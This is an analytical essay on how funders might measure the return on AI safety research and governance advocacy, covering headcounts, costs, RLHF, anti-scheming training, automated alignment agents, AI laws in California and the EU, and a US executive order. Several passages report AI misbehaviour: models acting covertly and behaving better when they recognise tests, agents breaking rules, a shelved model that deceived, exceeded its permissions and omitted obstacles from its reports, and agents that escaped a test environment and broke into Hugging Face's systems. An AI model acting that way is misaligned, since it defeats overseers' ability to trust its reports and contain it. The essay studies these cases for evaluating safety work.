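Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks the true ratio is between 3 and 4. In July 2026, the head of the think tank CeSIA cited this estimate, along with McAleese's figure of 500, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

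Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers between the two groups according to what their staff did, and divided support staff in proportion to each organisation's work. He left out government employees, technical researchers, field-builders and professors without a link to a policy or advocacy group. Some organisations prefer not to be known for work on AI risk, so he has not published the list, but he offered to share it privately with people who had a specific question about it.

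He left out the 10 people at his own organisation, CAIP, which was running out of money, and the 22 at Epoch AI. Adding all 10 CAIP staff as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, while adding Epoch's staff as researchers instead would raise it to 4.0.

The ratio of researchers to advocates depends more on the definition of advocacy than on either exclusion. BlueDot Impact defines advocacy as any activity aimed at influencing decisions in political, economic and social institutions, including public education and writing policy recommendations. If 50 of Green-Lowe's researchers mainly write recommendations, they would count as advocates under that definition, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. Anticipating a similar objection, Green-Lowe allowed for researchers spending a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, and still found almost three researchers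 for every advocate.

McAleese's table provides a rough check, although it covers the whole world. It lists 161 FTEs at organisations labelled "research" and 79 at those labelled "advocacy", a ratio of 2 to 1. A further 223 FTEs are at organisations labelled "governance", which could include either kind of work. The table is therefore consistent with Green-Lowe's claim that full-time advocates are a minority, but it can't confirm his ratio.

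Both Green-Lowe and the head of CeSIA conclude that governance work needs more advocates, and both run or have run organisations that would benefit. Green-Lowe argues that policy research reduces risk only when someone takes it to decision-makers, so each extra researcher adds little when there are few advocates. This is a reasonable argument, but the ratio of researchers to advocates does not establish it alone, because a headcount does not measure how much each group matters. Suppose the results of governance work are proportional to *R^r* × *A^a*, where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the number of advocates, and *r* and *a* describe how much each group matters. An extra advocate then adds *(a/r)* × *(R/A)* times as much as an extra researcher. At 3.6 researchers per advocate, an extra advocate adds 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher if the two groups matter equally, but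 only the same amount if research matters 3.6 times as much as advocacy.

One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that people can't switch between AI research and political persuasion as easily as money can, because few have the skills for both. Green-Lowe replied that he was comparing governance research with governance advocacy and had no complaint about technical research. His ratio is therefore relevant to how a funder spends a governance budget, but it gives no reason to move money out of technical safety. A reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* doubted that the safety practices it recommends that governments enforce are sufficient, but still suspected that a fair share of researchers below the top tier should move towards advocacy.

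### Why grants divided by staff do not give a cost per person

Estimates of funding per person depend heavily on which funding total is used. Dividing the event dataset's 2023 totals ($24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance) by the corrected 2025 headcounts gives about $41,000 per technical FTE and $38,000 per governance FTE. Few researchers or lobbyists in London, Washington or San Francisco cost that little to employ. Dividing the funders' combined 2025 total of $540 million by 1,093 people gives about $494,000 per person.

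The two answers differ by a factor of twelve because neither funding total matches the headcount. The 2023 sums are incomplete and predate the headcount by two years. The 2025 total includes multi-year commitments, computing costs and some money for other causes. Many of the people counted work for a developer or a government, so no foundation grant pays for them.

Dividing funding by headcount can give even stranger results for single organisations. Redwood Research has 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, and its 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving is worth about $35 million a year, or $3.5 million per person. The grant presumably also pays for computing and for staff Redwood had not yet hired in 2025. Epoch AI has 25 FTEs across both tables and receives about $23 million a year, or $0.9 million per person. These figures do not show that a researcher at Redwood costs four times as much as an analyst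 at Epoch.

A valid calculation would divide each organisation's spending in a year by its average number of staff that year, using a sample of organisations from each field. The result would still be an average cost, not the cost of the next hire. If a governance group can hire a former congressional aide for half the price of a machine learning engineer, the funder still has to judge whether the aide would do more than half as much good as the engineer.

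### What training programmes can show

Spending on training programmes gives a closer estimate of marginal cost, since its specific purpose is to add people. The useful figure is the cost per additional person, *C/[N(p − q)]*, where *C* is the programme's cost, *N* is the number of trainees, *p* is the share who go on to work in the field, and *q* is the share who would have done so anyway. Suppose a programme spends $1 million on 40 trainees and 80% of them enter the field, at a cost of $31,250 per placement. If 60% of the trainees would have entered anyway, the programme added only 8 people, at $125,000 each.

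Published figures rarely include more than *N* and *p*. The head of CeSIA, who also founded the bootcamp programme ML4Good, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that about 150 of ML4Good's roughly 400 alumni (about 38%) now work at places such as the EU AI Office, AISI and MATS. The essay gives no cost and no estimate of how many alumni would have found such work anyway. The destinations include both governance and technical organisations, so the programme's cost would have to be split between the two fields. MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. A very selective programme may admit people who already had a good chance of entering the field, so this higher rate does not make MATS the better investment. A fair comparison would need costs and an estimate of *q* for at least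 one governance programme and one technical programme that recruit from similarly experienced applicants.

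## Tracing what technical safety work has changed

Budgets and headcounts measure what goes into technical safety work. To judge the return, a funder has to trace what particular results changed. The ranking below orders results by the strength of the evidence for them.

| Rung | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A paper, dataset or tool that others can use | Nobody uses it |
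| Adopted | A developer applies it to its own models or decisions | It may not work, or may serve mainly commercial ends |
| Changes behaviour | A model misbehaves less in tests than it did before | The model may have learned to do well only in tests of that type |
| Holds outside the test | The change persists in real use | The failure may have little to do with catastrophe |
| Lowers risk | A sound argument that catastrophe is now less likely | The argument may rest on a false assumption |

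Results do not always follow this order. Researchers can show that a method changes a model's behaviour before any developer adopts it, and a developer can adopt a method without publishing evidence that it works.

Evidence for the top rung might be a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. So even a developer with full access to its own models still treats the top rung as a goal.

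### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of safety research that became a standard method for building AI products. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If the reward model scores answers A and B as *r(A)* and *r(B)*, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is *1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*. The researchers then train the original model to give answers that score highly.

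In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of training on human preferences, which they tried on video games and simulated robots. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. Developers now use human preferences on a large scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives two examples from published training procedures. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, and the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs with a related training method.

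RLHF clearly changes behaviour, and much of the change holds in everyday use, since chatbots trained this way follow ordinary instructions far better than language models without this training. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, however, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) criticise alignment research for overlooking side effects such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was still common enough in 2026 that Chen and colleagues chose it as one of their targets.

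Whether RLHF lowered the risk of catastrophe is disputed, because it also made AI more useful. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked this training. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Critics conclude that this research helped start a commercial race, which left less time to solve harder safety problems. Defenders, including Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, reply that developers could have made similar products with simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, and that RLHF gave researchers a base for more ambitious ways of supervising AI.

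Both the benefit and the harm depend on how soon developers would have found the method themselves. If they would have found it within a few months, the research did little to speed up AI, but a funder can also claim little credit for the safety gain. The net effect can easily change sign, as an invented example shows. Suppose the research made RLHF available 12 months early, and each of those months added 1 unit of safety. Suppose it also brought powerful AI forward, and each month of that reduced safety by 4 units. The net result is a gain of 4 units if powerful AI came 2 months sooner, but a loss of 4 units if it came 4 months sooner.

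The two companies paid for most of this work. OpenAI staff alone wrote the 2022 paper. However, OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it a grant, so philanthropy may have paid for part of the early research. Developers had a strong commercial reason to do this work without a donor once language models could be sold as assistants, but that reason was much weaker in 2017.

### Training models not to scheme

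A model schemes if it pretends to follow its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, a specialist testing group. The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

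The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. One principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to report violations. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained.

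The training reduced deception much less in more ordinary conversations. In an internal OpenAI test with conversations that resemble real use of its products, such as a user asking for help with code, the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, or by a factor of 2.2. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison and does not fully understand why the fall was smaller.

One possible reason is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, it schemed more, and when they added such thoughts, it schemed less. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary training to improve models' abilities made models more likely to recognise tests.

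If a model never acts covertly in a test it recognises, its measured rate of covert action is *(1 − s)u*, where *s* is the share of tests it recognises and *u* is its rate of covert action in the rest. On this assumption, if training had left *u* at 13%, o3 would have had to go from recognising no tests to recognising 97% of them for the measured rate to fall to 0.4%. If training had cut *u* by the factor of 2.2 seen in ordinary conversations, o3 would still have had to recognise about 93%. Test recognition alone could therefore explain the whole fall only if o3 came to recognise almost every test, but it could explain a large part of the fall at lower levels.

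On the ladder, the study shows a change in behaviour but provides only weak evidence that the change holds outside the test. The tests got further up the ladder than the training method. OpenAI included updated results in its report on GPT-5 and renewed its partnership with Apollo. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on external alignment tests by Apollo and by the UK's AISI.

Later models show a similar gap between constructed tests and realistic ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one OpenAI benchmark fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These measures differ in other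 ways too, but a grant assessor who saw only the benchmark could easily overestimate the improvement in real use.

OpenAI paid for most of the model training and computing. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments, and received limited access to the models' private reasoning. OpenAI was already working on deception and would probably have developed some training method without Apollo. Apollo's more distinctive contribution was that people outside the company designed the tests and analysed the results. A donor to Apollo could claim some credit for that, but not for the whole fall from 13% to 0.4%.

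### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on AI agents that do alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared their results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

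The researchers scored each method by the share of the "safety gap" it closed on three to five benchmarks. This share is *(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)*, so a model that rises from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half of its gap. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent could not succeed by focusing on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

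For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failures in most of a separate set of simulated conversations. A monitor found that the agents had broken the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded those attempts.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best methods are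 compared. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20%, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure. If all 28 humans had used their full eight hours, they would have cost $33,600, or $4,800 for each of the seven failures. On those figures the agents were about five times cheaper per failure, a smaller saving than the 37.5-fold difference in hourly rates. This excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models, the automated monitors, and the people who chose and checked the benchmarks.

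The saving on a whole research project depends on how much of the work agents can do. If they take over work that made up a share *f* of the original cost and do it at 1/*k* of that cost, the project costs *(1 − f) + f/k* of the original amount. With *k* at 37.5, the cost falls to 51% if agents take over half of the work and to 12% if they take over nine tenths. A grant would buy about two to eight times as much research.

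The donor's return might rise by less than that. Anthropic released the agents' software, so other developers don't need a grant to search for fixes to well-measured failures, and each further fix may add less. A donor's money would then be better spent on the work that stays expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

Automated research can also do harm if people trust it too much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither they nor human reviewers notice, and a developer would then be confident in a model that it had failed to align. The agents in the August study worked on problems with ready-made tests, so their success is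 weak evidence that they can do these harder tasks. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, leads Resolution, the new alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funds.

In a further experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, they brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score covers only the ten chosen failures, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The study shows that the agents can change a model's behaviour, including in some tests they did not train for, but it does not cover real use. Two of its three authors work at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows programme, and the third is at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic has its own reasons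 to automate this work and would probably have done so without a grant.

### A cancelled release

Safety research can also change what a developer decides to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also fallen short in how it told users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

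OpenAI had other reasons for caution besides the tests. It was already under scrutiny for security incidents involving its models, and it had paused training of its most capable models. A model that ignores the limits of a task is also a poor product for business customers. The alignment tests contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have released the same model without the security incidents and the scrutiny.

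OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), 50 days after the announcement that it had shelved GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. The delay kept a worse model from the public, but the replacement still had a weakness in reporting, which was one of Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

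The result reaches "adopted" because OpenAI used alignment tests to make a costly decision. To estimate the harm avoided, an assessor would need to know how much more harm GPT-6.1 would have caused than GPT-6 Astra, which stayed in use. OpenAI paid for the internal tests. Grants may have helped outside researchers develop ideas behind the tests, but the public accounts of the decision do not credit any grantee.

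Technical safety work may also lead to other decisions. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, and employees of both companies think some unreleased models may never reach the public. Cancelled releases are hard to count because a company can drop a model without announcing it.

### How much of the research comes from developers

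Developers paid for most of the work in these four cases. Publication records suggest that they also have a large influence more generally, though they do not write most of the papers. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies account for 383 of the papers, or 33%. Dividing each paper among its authors' institutions raises their share to roughly 36%.

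Developers' role looks larger when measured by citations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The data also appear to leave out OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research in the dataset, on safety or otherwise. One missing paper can therefore change a company's total substantially. Popular methods also attract citations partly because they help build products.

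These figures do not measure the developers' share of the whole field. Strauss and colleagues left out nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI, which receive many of the grants discussed earlier. Their definition of safety also covers subjects such as bias and misinformation. Developers also support outside research, so an author's employer does not always show who paid. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money for the UK's Alignment Project, and UK AISI lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the other backers.

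A donor can learn more from the papers' subjects than from the overall share. Companies have the most influence in alignment and model testing, where a grant is more likely to pay for work a developer would have done anyway. After dividing papers among institutions, Strauss and colleagues found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy. They argue that companies have little incentive to publish findings that could hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Research on these risks depends more on outside money, but it often needs data that only the developers hold.

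### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, safeguards failed to keep OpenAI agents inside a test environment, and the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

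The failure is evidence against assuming that technical safety measures hold outside the test. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that developers should not rely solely on isolating capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them across most settings. It still uses containment as one of several layers of protection, so its experience does not show that containment research is worthless. But the experience does show that a funder should value a safeguard by how it performs when a model works against it.

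The incident also showed a use for grants that the four earlier cases do not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three researchers' work at OpenAI's offices over six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which received one of the 2023 grants in the earlier table. Coefficient Giving, one of Redwood's funders, mentions the investigation as an example of Redwood's work.

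OpenAI published its own technical report, but its investigation of itself could not be independent. The outside investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set the terms of access and could redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that laws might have to require fuller access.

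The direct cost was small, at most 18 person-days on site (three people over six days) plus the time to write the report. The investigation was unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so the groups' other funding had to cover it. But a donor could not have bought this work by funding only those days in August, because it relied on expertise in testing and controlling AI agents that earlier funding had paid people to build. It is also unclear how many of OpenAI's later changes came from the investigators' findings, since the attack itself gave the company ample reason to act.

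### What can be measured per dollar

The automated research study comes closest to measuring a return in dollars. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. If each search cost the full $960 in model fees, each percentage point closed cost between $10 and $37. These prices are useful for comparing two ways of reducing the same failure, but they cannot show whether a point on deception is worth more than a point on privacy, or whether closing either one makes a catastrophe less likely.

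For the other results, even the costs are missing.

| Result | What someone can count | Public cost | What a return would also require |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Models trained with it | No total | Its effect on the pace of AI, and when developers would have found it |
| Anti-scheming training | Covert actions in tests | None | Behaviour in real use, when a model does not suspect a test |
| Automated researchers | Share of the safety gap closed | Up to $960 per failure in model fees | Whether the gains last through further training and real use |
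| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until a successor | None | The extra harm that a release would have caused |
| Hugging Face investigation | One report, up to 18 person-days on site | None | Which changes OpenAI would not have made without it |

Funders could fill some of these gaps. A grant agreement could require a research group to record the cost of each project, including computing, and to report a year later whether any developer had adopted the result. The funder could also pay a separate group to repeat the main test on newer models. Funders could then calculate the cost per adopted method and per lasting improvement, which are both better measures than papers per dollar. These measures would still undervalue the readiness of groups like METR and Redwood to investigate serious incidents, because in a year without one, that readiness would produce nothing to count.

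## Tracing what governance work has changed

New laws are easy to find, but it is harder to learn what companies do differently because of them, or how much any one organisation helped to pass them. The ladder below orders legal and institutional results the same way as the technical ones.

| Rung | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal published | A draft law, or a report with specific terms | No official takes it up |
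| Taken into a law or institution | A signed act or order, or a new public body | Late amendments may have removed the parts that mattered |
| Put into force | Duties apply, and an authority can enforce them | The authority may lack staff or political support |
| Obeyed | Companies do what the rule requires | They might have done it without the rule |
| Shown to lower risk | A sound argument that catastrophe is now less likely | The required practice may not work |

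A governance result can also move back down the ladder, because a later government can repeal a rule or delay it.

### California's veto and its narrower law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account, credits much of the bill's detail and backing to three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

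The bill passed the legislature even though 165 companies and organisations registered against it, by San Francisco Public Press's count. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure.

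A grant assessor reviewing the campaign at the end of 2024 would have put it on the lowest rung. But after the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was rewriting another bill, SB 53, to follow them (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

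SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

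The bill lost several provisions as it moved through the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes, most of which weakened the bill.

| Provision | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
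| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) | Reportable | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California held that the attack did not meet SB 53's incident-reporting threshold. The law's final text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Ziosi et al. (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law aims to produce evidence for later policy, so this is a serious gap.

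On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents, apparently without relying on SB 53. The two claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. Without a sign that it does, the lawsuit is weak evidence that the SB 53 campaign led to enforcement.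 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 has therefore reached the "put into force" stage, and outsiders can see only part of what happens at the next one. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but companies may redact trade secrets, and San Francisco Public Press reports that the state has no authority to review the redactions. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summary of them is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals.

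Even full compliance with SB 53 would not show that the law had changed much. Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), one of the bill's sponsors, described it as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. If a company would have kept those commitments anyway, the law did not cause it to do so. EU rules also press the same companies to document how they manage risks. Meta may be the most informative case because SB 53 covers it but it has not signed the EU's voluntary code for developers. If Meta publishes more about its risk management than it used to, voluntary promises and the EU code are less likely to be the reason, although EU law still applies to Meta.

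It is equally hard to say who deserves credit for the law. Encode and groups linked to the Economic Security Project sponsored both bills. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode as one of the main groups behind a coalition of more than 20 organisations that wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53. But the governor's experts supplied the principles, Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with an industry group. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made the late edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

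The available cost figures are mainly for industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*, four industry groups registered almost $500,000 of lobbying in California in half a year, across many bills. Three of the four opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments. Estimating the cost of passing the law would require knowing what its sponsors spent on both bills. The $4 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in the earlier table can't be used as that figure, because Senator Scott Wiener's press release on the veto lists a separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as the co-sponsor.

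The cost of passing SB 53 should include the money spent on SB 1047, the failed bill that preceded it. If advocates spent $3 million on SB 1047 and $1 million on SB 53, then $4 million is a better estimate of the cost per law than $1 million, because the veto of SB 1047 led to the experts' report on which SB 53 is based. Including other failed campaigns that the same donors funded would raise the cost further.

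SB 53 may also have influenced other states. Ziosi credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. New York's legislature had already passed its bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53, but the governor had not yet approved it, so California's example could have affected the final terms. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. The main duties under the RAISE Act and SB 315 start in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to see their effects.

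### European rules with powers to fine

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 without special rules for general-purpose AI, the versatile models behind products such as chatbots. National governments added such rules during 2022, and the final act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on these models. Their providers' duties began to apply a year later, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

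That power is much stronger than California's. The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

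The AI Office used its investigative powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. By early December, the Commission appeared not to have fined any provider under the new powers.

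These requests are the best public evidence on whether companies obey the rules. Some of that evidence is unfavourable, because dozens of companies had not published training summaries a year after the duty to do so began to apply. A request is a preliminary step and does not establish a breach. The AI Office has not named the companies that received the safety questions or published their answers, so outsiders cannot tell how well developers comply with the part of the law that matters most for catastrophic risk.

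Several developers had promised to follow the rules before anyone could fine them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the voluntary code for general-purpose AI, while X signed only its safety and security chapter. Companies may have signed because they feared later penalties, but they may also have been committing to things they already did.

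Assigning credit for the rules is difficult because so many people had reasons to want them. Nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute pressed the EU to cover general-purpose AI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the subject urgent for politicians. It is an obvious alternative explanation for the strength of the final rules, but it cannot explain why governments had begun drafting such rules earlier that year. A donor claiming credit would have to show which provisions the nonprofits proposed and how the drafts then changed.

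Advocates also try to influence enforcement. Shortly before August, SaferAI and other groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early. The first requests followed within weeks, so the letter may have helped. But the AI Office may have planned to start as soon as the law allowed, and the Hugging Face attack in July gave it another reason to act. The Commission also faced pressure against enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

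A package of amendments has already delayed parts of the AI Act, moving the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. A grant assessor who treated those rules as certain in 2024 would have credited them with effects in years when they will not apply.

### An executive order that lasted less than fifteen months

A major governance result in the United States lasted less than 15 months. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

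One of the more specific claims of philanthropic influence concerns the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key part in drafting it, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The grants also funded much other work, so the full $15 million can't be counted as money spent on the order. Officials had other sources for the same ideas, too. In July 2023, for example, seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

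An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so it is quicker to obtain than a law but also easier to cancel. If a rule produces *v* units of good in each year it lasts, and has a constant chance *h* of being cancelled at the end of each year, its expected total is *v/h* units. Suppose an order produces 10 units a year and has a 50% chance of cancellation each year, while a weaker law produces 2 units a year and has a 5% chance. The order's expected total is 20 units and the law's is 40.

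Some of the work around the order outlasted it. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test models and develop standards. In 2025, the Trump administration kept the institute but changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the order. An assessor who gave the order no value after January 2025 would leave out the institute and the threshold, although they might both have come about without the order.

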